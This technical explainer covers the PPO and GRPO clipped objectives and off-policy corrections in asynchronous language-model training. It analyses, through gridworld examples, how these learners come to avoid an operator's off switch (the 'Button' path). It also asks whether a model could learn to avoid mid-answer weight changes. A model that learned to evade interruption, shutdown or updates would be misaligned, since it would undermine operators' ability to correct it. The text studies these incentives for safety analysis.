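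An ordinary policy gradient step uses each batch once. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to use it several times, but found that repeating the ordinary step on the same data often changed the policy destructively. Their objective for one sample is

min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ), where ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

Here π_old is the policy that collected the batch, and π_new is the policy in training. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The learner maximises the average over the batch.

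For a Go sample with an advantage of 3 in the example, the objective rises as Go becomes more probable, from 3 at a ratio of 1 to 3.6 at a ratio of 1.2, where the policy chooses Go 84% of the time. Above that ratio, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one, so the objective stays at 3.6 and the sample contributes no gradient.

The advantage of a Stop sample is −7, so the objective rises as Stop becomes less probable, from −7 at a ratio of 1 to −5.6 at a ratio of 0.8, where the policy chooses Stop 24% of the time. At lower ratios, the objective stays at −5.6.

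Taking the minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If updates on other samples have raised Stop's ratio to 1.5, the objective is the unclipped −10.5 instead of the clipped −8.4, so this sample's gradient still lowers the ratio. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested a version without the minimum on simulated robots, and it failed on every task. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes the same asymmetry as a one-sided trust region, where a trust region is the area around the old policy in which the learner treats its data as reliable.

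Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty instead of a clip averaged 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty on changes to the policy, the average was −0.39, because the agent ended up much worse than random on one task.

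### Where PPO leaves on-policy learning

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) used a typical PPO set-up. The agent collected 65,536 steps, split them into eight minibatches and went through them three times, making 24 updates. At the first update, the old and new policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and PPO takes an ordinary on-policy step. By the last update, the data come from a policy that is 23 updates old, so they are slightly off-policy, though far less so than the data in DQN's buffer.

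The ratio corrects only for the difference in how likely the old and new policies are to take the sampled action. The advantage estimate and the mix of visited states still come from the old policy.

In the example without an operator, the old policy chose Go 70% of the time, so the returns from Short in the batch average 7, and the samples from Start push the agent towards Button. Suppose Go reaches 84% after some updates. Short is now worth 8.4, more than Button's 8, but the remaining updates still use the old returns. A full correction would also multiply each of these returns by the ratio for the action in Corridor, giving 0.7 × 1.2 × 10 = 8.4. PPO does not do this, but the next batch will contain the better returns.

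*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this mismatch in its bound on PPO's error. The mismatch term grows with the length of the task and with how far the policy is allowed to move on one batch, so the error can be small when the policy has changed by only a few updates. The proof assumes that the data come from an earlier version of the agent's own policy.

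### What the clip fails to hold

An action's probability can change by more than 20% per batch despite PPO's clipping. Wang and colleagues measured ratios of new to old probability above 4 on all their robot tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios ended outside the clipping range. A sample outside the range stops contributing to the update, but the other samples can push its ratio further out because they all share one network. The conditions for this held for 25% to 45% of the samples, depending on the task.

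Even keeping the ratio in range would not guarantee that the new policy stays close to the old one. Suppose a policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the sample contains only the first. The policy can keep that action at 50% while moving almost all of the third action's probability to the second. The ratio stays at 1, but the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much the old and new probabilities differ, can grow without limit. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticizes clipping for leaving unsampled actions unconstrained.

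Improving the clipped objective also doesn't guarantee a better policy. The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped objective, but *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) points out that it is not a lower bound on the actual gain in reward. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not limit the change itself.

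Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, also found that the largest ratios were consistently outside the clipping range, while the average KL divergence stayed small. They then asked how much of PPO's success comes from the clip and how much from details of the standard code, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. The table shows average rewards, each taken over at least 80 trained agents.

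| Task | Standard PPO | No clip, details tuned | Clip, no extra details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 | 2,735 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 | 2,142 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 674 |

Wang and colleagues disagree that the clip matters so little, because their agents failed on every task without it. The two results may be compatible. Engstrom and colleagues retuned the unclipped version and chose policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO. The smaller steps probably had much of the same effect as the clip. If so, the clip is a convenient way to slow learning, and other ways of slowing it can replace the clip.

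### The operator appears in neither half of the ratio

Suppose the operator now forces Stop in Corridor half the time, while the agent's own policy chooses Go 95% of the time. PPO stores the probability its own policy assigned to each action. At the first update, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the ratio is 1 for every sample, including the forced Stops.

The returns from Short average 4.75. If the agent chooses Short and Button equally often at Start, V(Start) is 6.375, so the advantage is about −1.6 for Short and +1.6 for Button. Without the operator, Short's advantage would be +0.75. The clip only slows the agent's response to the operator. If the clip held exactly, the probability of Button could still rise from 50% to 60% on the first batch, 72% on the second and 86% on the third. Even if the agent became certain to choose Go in Corridor, Short would be worth only 5, compared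 with 8 for Button.

A2C learned to press the button in the off-switch gridworld, and PPO's first step on each batch is essentially the same kind of update. The returns would likewise include the effect of a worn motor, so PPO would avoid the corridor in that case too.

Whether the log contains proposed or executed actions makes little difference to Short. Conrad and colleagues, for example, computed their drones' ratios from the stored probabilities of the proposed actions. In Corridor itself, however, logging executed actions creates a new problem, because PPO treats the forced Stops as the agent's own choices and errors in V no longer cancel.

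Suppose that Stop earns 2 instead of 0 and that V starts at 0. Both actions then seem to have positive advantages, 10 for Go and 2 for Stop. Without an operator, the average push on the log-odds of Go is 0.95 × 10 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.38, so Go becomes more probable. With the operator, it is 0.475 × 10 × 0.05 − 0.525 × 2 × 0.95 = −0.76, so Go becomes less probable and the agent starts to imitate the operator. Once V rises to its correct value of 5.8, the average push makes Go more probable again. This may partly explain why PPO did badly in Krasowski and colleagues' drone tests when it learned from executed actions.

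### Executed probabilities in the denominator

Dividing by the probability that the agent actually executed the action would not fix this, because neither sample would give any gradient. With Stop back at 0, the ratio for Go becomes 0.95/0.475 = 2, and the ratio for Stop becomes 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. Both samples are on the flat part of the objective, since Go has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, while Stop has a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8.

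An untrained agent would have the same difficulty. If its own policy chooses Go and Stop with equal probability, the ratios are 2 for Go and 0.67 for Stop, and the agent again learns nothing from either sample. If Corridor had a separate parameter, the agent would keep choosing at random there, so Short would be worth only 2.5. In a network, updates for other states might still change the policy at Corridor, but not reliably in the right direction.

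The clip produces this result because it treats an override the same way as a large policy update. In Schulman and colleagues' illustration of a first update on a simulated robot, the old and new policies differed by a KL divergence of about 0.02. In Corridor, the executed policy and the agent's own policy differ by about 0.9 before any learning.

Hilton and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of ratios that the clip affects, and suspecting the learning rate if that share is much above 20% with several passes over the data. But if the ratio's denominator is the probability with which the action was executed, frequent overrides could push the share above that level at any learning rate.

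### Two jobs for the old policy

Hilton and colleagues argue that PPO's old policy does two separate jobs. It supplies the denominator that corrects for where the data came from, and it serves as the reference point from which the clip measures change. The first job requires the behaviour policy. For the second, any recent policy will do, and they call it the proximal policy. Their decoupled objective uses one policy for each:

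(π_prox / π_behav) × min( ρ A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ), where ρ = π_new / π_prox.

They tested it by delaying the learner's use of data by a fixed number of iterations, a delay called staleness. One iteration is one round of collecting data and training. On 16 video games, ordinary PPO got worse with even a little staleness. Using a recent policy in the ratio gave the wrong correction and made training unstable, while using the behaviour policy made the clip slow learning. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old, or more than 500,000 steps.

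The same separation fixes the update in Corridor. The proximal policy is the agent's own policy at the start of the batch, and the behaviour policy is the executed one. The weights of 2 and 0.095 are now applied outside the clip, and ρ starts at 1, so both samples contribute to the update. Their average push on the log-odds of Go is 0.475, the same as without an operator, and errors in V cancel again.

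This works only if the program stores the executed probabilities, because the outer weight is 1 on fresh data if it stores the agent's own probabilities instead. The noise also grows with θ, as it does with plain importance sampling. At θ = 0.99, each Go sample has a weight of 100. Hilton and colleagues kept the ratio of the new policy to the behaviour policy below 100 for numerical stability, so a more reliable off switch would give weights above their limit.

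The decoupled objective does not correct the agent's choice at Start. The operator does not act there, so the weight is 1, and Short's advantage still contains the rewards that followed the operator's actions. Short is still valued at 4.75, and the agent takes Button.

Correcting V alone would not help much. Suppose V(Corridor) were 9.5, its value without the operator. The next temporal-difference error would then average 4.75 − 9.5 = −4.75. With λ = 0.95, the value of Short used in the advantage estimate would be 9.5 − 0.95 × 4.75, or about 5.0. The agent would take Short only if λ were below about 0.32. The designer would have to either correct the later errors too, as V-trace does when it has the executed probabilities, or treat interruptions as cut-offs and bootstrap there.

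The decoupled objective also doesn't correct the advantages for stale data, yet Hilton and colleagues' agents learned well from them. Policies a few iterations apart probably behave similarly, but an operator's overrides keep the behavior that generates the data different from the policy being trained, as they do for Peng's Q(λ).

### Can a policy-search method ignore interruptions?

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. In its usual form, PPO fails to ignore interruptions because of how it estimates the consequences of an action, not because of the policy gradient.

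Suppose the learner had a separate value for each action, with Expected Sarsa's update averaging over the agent's own policy. It could then calculate the policy gradient by averaging over all actions in a state, instead of using only the one in the log:

Σ_b ∇π(b | s) × Q(s, b).

The agent chooses Short because that update gives it a value of 9.5 whatever the operator does. So a policy gradient method can be unaffected by interruptions in a simple case, although this method needs action values, which PPO does not learn.

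That does not meet Orseau and Armstrong's definition, which requires the agent's policy to become optimal. Su and colleagues prove only that PPO approaches a point where small changes no longer help, up to a remaining error. Their proof also assumes that every action keeps some minimum probability.

PPO does not clearly match any of Langlois and Everitt's four objectives either. In the corridor with the operator who reads the policy, it behaves like Empirical Sarsa because it compares individual actions rather than whole policies. Go always earns more than Stop, so PPO keeps making Go more probable, even past the 90% limit that triggers the override, and the agent then takes Button.

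Clipping can respond differently when the override is part of the policy that PPO trains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes shields that multiply each action's probability by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to sum to 1. PPO can train through this calculation, so the ratio's numerator and denominator both use the shielded probabilities, as they do with correct action masking.

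Suppose such a shield rates Go as 50% safe and Stop as completely safe. If the agent's own policy chooses Go 95% of the time, the shielded policy chooses it about 90% of the time. But PPO can raise the agent's own probability of Go to 99.9%, which raises the shielded probability to 99.8%. The shield then has almost no effect, even though the ratio is now correct.

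## What happens when a language model changes while it is still generating?

In ordinary PPO, a single version of the policy produces each batch of data. Some systems for training large language models instead replace the model's weights partway through an answer, and the new version continues from the text the old one wrote. The learner then reweights the words of the answer to account for the change. The reweighting itself does not train the model to anticipate or resist later changes, but the rewards can include the effects of a mid-answer change or cut-off.

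### Answers as episodes

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In mathematics and programming tasks, software checks the finished answer, so the only reward comes at the end.

Many developers train such models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a version of PPO that does without a value network. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the method. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

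A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The learner then applies PPO's clipped objective, with one importance ratio per token.

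GRPO is as sensitive to an operator's interventions as PPO is. If the corridor were a two-token answer and the operator forced Stop half the time, GRPO would also make Button more likely.

Writing the answers takes much longer than learning from them. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 processors to generate text and 16 to train. In a simple system, training can't start until the model has finished the longest answer in the batch, so many processors sit idle. Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time, but the model then trains on answers generated by older versions of itself.

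### Four kinds of mismatch

The model that wrote an answer can differ from the model in training for several reasons. One reason, familiar from PPO, is that the learner makes several updates on one batch. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch for GRPO and two of its variants. Accuracy fell for all three algorithms as the number of updates rose from 4 to 16. Even so, 80% to 95% of the tokens passed a test for being effectively on-policy, so most of the mismatch was in a minority of tokens.

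In asynchronous training, an answer may wait in a queue while the learner updates the model on other answers. By the time the learner trains on it, the answer comes from an older version of the model.

Software also matters, because generation and training usually run on different programs, each optimised for its own job, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Khatri and colleagues found that using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the pass rate that training was approaching from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision made little difference when they trained a model of the same size with their final recipe, which used an objective more tolerant of these mismatches.

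That objective uses truncated importance sampling. Each token's weight is its probability under the training software divided by its probability under the generating software, up to a fixed limit. A token that exceeds the limit stays in the update with its weight capped, whereas PPO's clip can remove a token from the update. Khatri and colleagues tried limits of 4, 5 and 8 and saw no significant difference.

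As when an operator overrides an agent, the correction depends on the log, which here must contain the probabilities the generator used. If a program recomputed them with the training software instead, the ratio of new to old probabilities on fresh data would be 1, and the numerical mismatch between the generator and the training software would go uncorrected.

The remaining mismatch arises when the weights change in the middle of an answer.

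### Replacing the weights in mid-answer

Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a system that works like this:

1. A generating machine writes answers token by token. It keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves it from processing the whole text again for each new token.
2. When the learner finishes a training step, the system pauses every unfinished answer.
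3. The machine loads the new weights, deletes the cache and recomputes it from the existing text.
4. The new version writes the next token and carries on until the answer ends or another set of weights arrives.
5. A checker scores the finished answer, and the learner trains on it once.

The pause changes neither the text nor the task. Only the model that continues the text is different.

In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) send out new weights after every update. They keep the old cache to save time, so the new version continues from intermediate results that the old one computed. They simulated answers of up to 2,048 tokens with weight changes along the way. These mixed answers stayed closer to what the newest version would have written than answers written entirely by an old version. Keeping the old cache made them only slightly less close.

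Fu and colleagues prove that a single behaviour policy can describe an answer written by more than one version of a model, so such an answer can still fit PPO's assumption that one old policy chose every action. This works because the state contains all the text so far, so no state occurs twice in an answer. Suppose version 7 writes the first 400 tokens and version 8 writes the rest. A single policy can act like version 7 until the answer has 400 tokens and like version 8 afterwards. Sampling the whole answer from this policy gives the same probabilities as switching versions after token 400.

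The proof shows that the denominator of each importance ratio should be the token's probability under the version of the model that generated it. It doesn't show that training on such data works well. To make training work well, Fu and colleagues limit the age of the data and use Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective, which separates the behaviour policy from the policy that the clip uses as its reference.

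Asynchronous training saves a lot of time. Fu and colleagues' system trained a model with 7 billion parameters in 25 hours, while a synchronous version took 58. The two scored almost the same on a mathematics competition, at 63.1% and 63.0%. Much of the saving comes from running generation and training in parallel. Changing weights in mid-answer made generation 17% faster for a model of this size.

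### How old can an answer be?

Fu and colleagues varied the maximum staleness, measured in training steps of four updates each, while training a small model on mathematics. The table shows scores on the AIME 2024 competition.

| Maximum staleness | Standard PPO | Decoupled objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
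| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With the decoupled objective, training on data up to eight steps old, or about 32 updates, reduced accuracy only slightly. Each figure comes from a single run, and standard PPO did worse with data up to four steps old than with data up to eight, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

Allowing a little staleness gives most of the speedup. In a smaller set-up with eight processors, allowing one step of staleness raised throughput by 76%. Raising the limit from one step to 16 added only another 9%.

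Other systems have settled on similar limits. Khatri and colleagues found that lags of up to 4 and up to 8 steps worked equally well. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, conventional training was stable with up to 32 updates per batch, though already less effective at 32, and diverged at 64. When they updated the model mid-answer instead, some tokens were more than 50,000 training samples old, or about 49 updates, but these were the earliest tokens of long answers. They measured the overall mismatch by the effective sample size, which is 1 when all importance weights are equal and would be 0.5 if half of them were 2 and half were 0. By this measure, the data from training with mid-answer updates were about as close to on-policy as those from conventional training with 8 updates per batch.

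Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained on answers that were at least 256 updates old. Across six models, GRPO's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks was 2.6 to 10.6 points lower than with nearly fresh data. Without the clip, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, but then collapsed. The old answers therefore still contained useful information, and the clip was discarding some of it.

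The clip affected few tokens, about 1.2% in one model, but it tended to affect those where the model had been uncertain what to write next. Many were words such as "thus" and "verify" that start or connect steps of reasoning. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also found that widening the clipping range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 restored strong early learning on old data. It attributed the later collapse to tokens in poor answers that the current model had already made much less probable.

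Zheng and colleagues replace the clip with a limit on the whole batch. Their method, M2PO, squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and removes the most extreme tokens until the average of the squares is at most 0.04. For example, if 8 tokens have a ratio of 2 and 92 have a ratio of 1, the average is 0.038, so M2PO keeps them all. The standard clip would exclude all 8 if their advantages were positive. M2PO trained on data 256 updates old scored between 0.5 points below and 3.6 points above GRPO trained on nearly fresh data. Some of this may reflect a better clip rather than a tolerance for old data, since GRPO used the standard clip. The scores also come from each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks.

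A method that is stable at one level of staleness may be unstable at another. Truncated importance sampling worked well for Khatri and colleagues at a lag of 8, but in Zheng and colleagues' test at a lag of 256, both it and Fu and colleagues' objective broke down early. Training can also collapse after a smooth start. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds had nearly identical learning curves and then all collapsed in the same batch. *BAPO* (2025) reports two possible warning signs. As data got older, GRPO clipped more tokens and its policy lost randomness faster.

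### Learning from anyone's answers

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training on old data works at all. The paper studies a simplified GRPO, without clipping or an importance ratio, that averages (reward − group average) × ∇ log π over the answers. The usual justification for this update holds only if the current model wrote those answers.

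Their derivation doesn't. It starts from a different goal, to maximise reward minus a penalty τ times the KL divergence from the current model π_t. At the optimum, the quantity

reward − τ × log( π(answer) / π_t(answer) )

is the same for every answer to a prompt. The learner can therefore take any group of answers, whoever wrote them, and penalise the squared differences in this quantity between pairs. One gradient step on that penalty turns out to be the simplified GRPO update.

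This makes the update meaningful on old data but doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.8 and 0, and an old model generated them 5%, 50% and 45% of the time. The average reward is 0.45. If each answer has its own parameter, the average update to that parameter is proportional to the answer's frequency times the difference between its reward and the average. This is about 0.03 for the best answer and 0.18 for the second best. Training on these data forever would make the model converge to the second-best answer. Fresh data or a correct importance ratio would prevent this.

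Yao and colleagues conclude that clipping matters much more than importance sampling in GRPO, because clipping limits how far the model moves on poor data. They also find that the clipping range can often be much wider than usual. This fits the experiments with old data, as long as some limit remains.

### Does the model learn to expect the next update?

None of these corrections trains the model to predict or resist a later change, because neither the importance ratio nor the clip contains a term for how a future version will behave.

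However, a weight change partway through an answer can affect its reward. In the two-token corridor without an operator, version 1 might write Short before the weights change, leaving version 2 to write the next token. If version 1 would choose Go 70% of the time and version 2 chooses it 95% of the time, answers that begin with Short earn an average of 9.5 instead of 7. Button earns 8, so the weight change makes GRPO favour Short over Button as the first token. The ratio for the first token doesn't correct this, because it compares the two versions' probabilities of Short, not of Go.

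If weight changes regularly did damage, the model could learn to avoid them. Suppose version 2 chose Go only 60% of the time. Short would then average 6, and GRPO would favour Button, which ends the answer before the new weights can affect it. Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky in much the same way.

In practice, a model is unlikely to learn to avoid weight changes during an answer. Updates usually improve its later choices, and their timing depends on when the learner finishes a step, so the model can do little to avoid them except give shorter answers. In Piché and colleagues' experiments, the model learned as much per sample with mid-answer changes as with conventional training at 8 or 16 updates per batch, so any damage must have been small. But those experiments measured rewards and did not test whether the model had learned to avoid weight changes.

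Changes to the model after it finishes an answer do not affect that answer's reward. Indirect effects, such as the cooperation with past selves that Krueger and colleagues found, are also less likely because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt from about the same time. If earlier answers had made every later one better, the group average would rise too and the advantages would stay the same. This reasoning applies only to what the updates reinforce. A model might still predict that it will be retrained because its training data describes how such models are trained.

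### Length limits and time-outs

Stops from outside have a more direct effect. If an answer reaches the length limit before it gives a result, the checker normally counts it as wrong, and training penalizes every token in it. The model learns to finish in time, just as an on-policy agent learns to avoid an operator who stops it. Designers often want the model to learn this, just as they may want an agent to finish its work before a nightly shutdown.

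Some designers explicitly penalize long outputs. Khatri and colleagues tested a penalty that begins at 12,000 tokens and grows to a full point at 14,000. It did not improve on their usual method, which interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. Their software inserts a message that time is up and ends the reasoning, and the model then writes its final answer.

Software that inserts words into a model's answer when time runs out is overriding the model in Orseau and Armstrong's sense, because it chooses tokens in the model's place. If training treated the inserted words as the model's own, good answers would teach the model to write those words itself. Excluding them from the update prevents this. But the update still reinforces or discourages the tokens before them based on how the interrupted answer turned out, so the model still learns to have something ready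 when time runs out.

Another option is to mask answers that run too long, so they don't contribute to the update. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, did this to avoid penalizing sound reasoning merely for its length. Masking seems to make the model indifferent to the length limit, but it deletes interrupted episodes, which Orseau and Armstrong warned against.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of how deleting interrupted episodes can reverse an agent's choice. Without discounting, action *a* is worth 1/3 and action *b* is worth 1/2. After action *a*, some episodes pass through a bad state where the agent is always interrupted. If the learner deletes those episodes, *a* appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent switches to *a* and gets interrupted more often.

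The same can happen with answers. Suppose a model can solve a type of problem by a short method, which is right 60% of the time, or a long one, which finishes within the limit 40% of the time and is then right 90% of the time. The unfinished attempts are mostly going in circles, and only 20% of them would have reached the right result with more time. The calculated success rates are:

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Long method | Short method | Method the model learns |
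|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 36% | 60% | Short |
| Mask them | 90% | 60% | Long |
| Let them finish | 48% | 60% | Short |

Masking pushes the model toward the method that is worse both with and without the limit. It also leads to more unfinished answers, which leave less data to learn from. Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off. With their final recipe, fewer than 5% were cut off during most of their 8-billion-parameter model's training.

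When a time limit cuts an episode short, Pardo and colleagues propose filling in the missing reward with an estimate of the state's value. GRPO can't do this because it doesn't learn value estimates. If the limit exists only to keep the machines busy and isn't part of the task, a system that can pause an answer could instead save it and let the model finish it later.

Time-outs can be harder to handle when the model uses tools. Zheng and colleagues mention programming tasks in which a single run can take over 100 minutes. If a slow server causes a time-out, counting the run as a failure penalizes the model for the server's delay, but masking timed-out runs mostly removes long ones from training. A rule that discards data for being too old also tends to remove long answers, because they take the longest to generate. Fu and colleagues keep their data fresh by holding back new requests when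 the learner falls behind and training on the oldest finished answers first.
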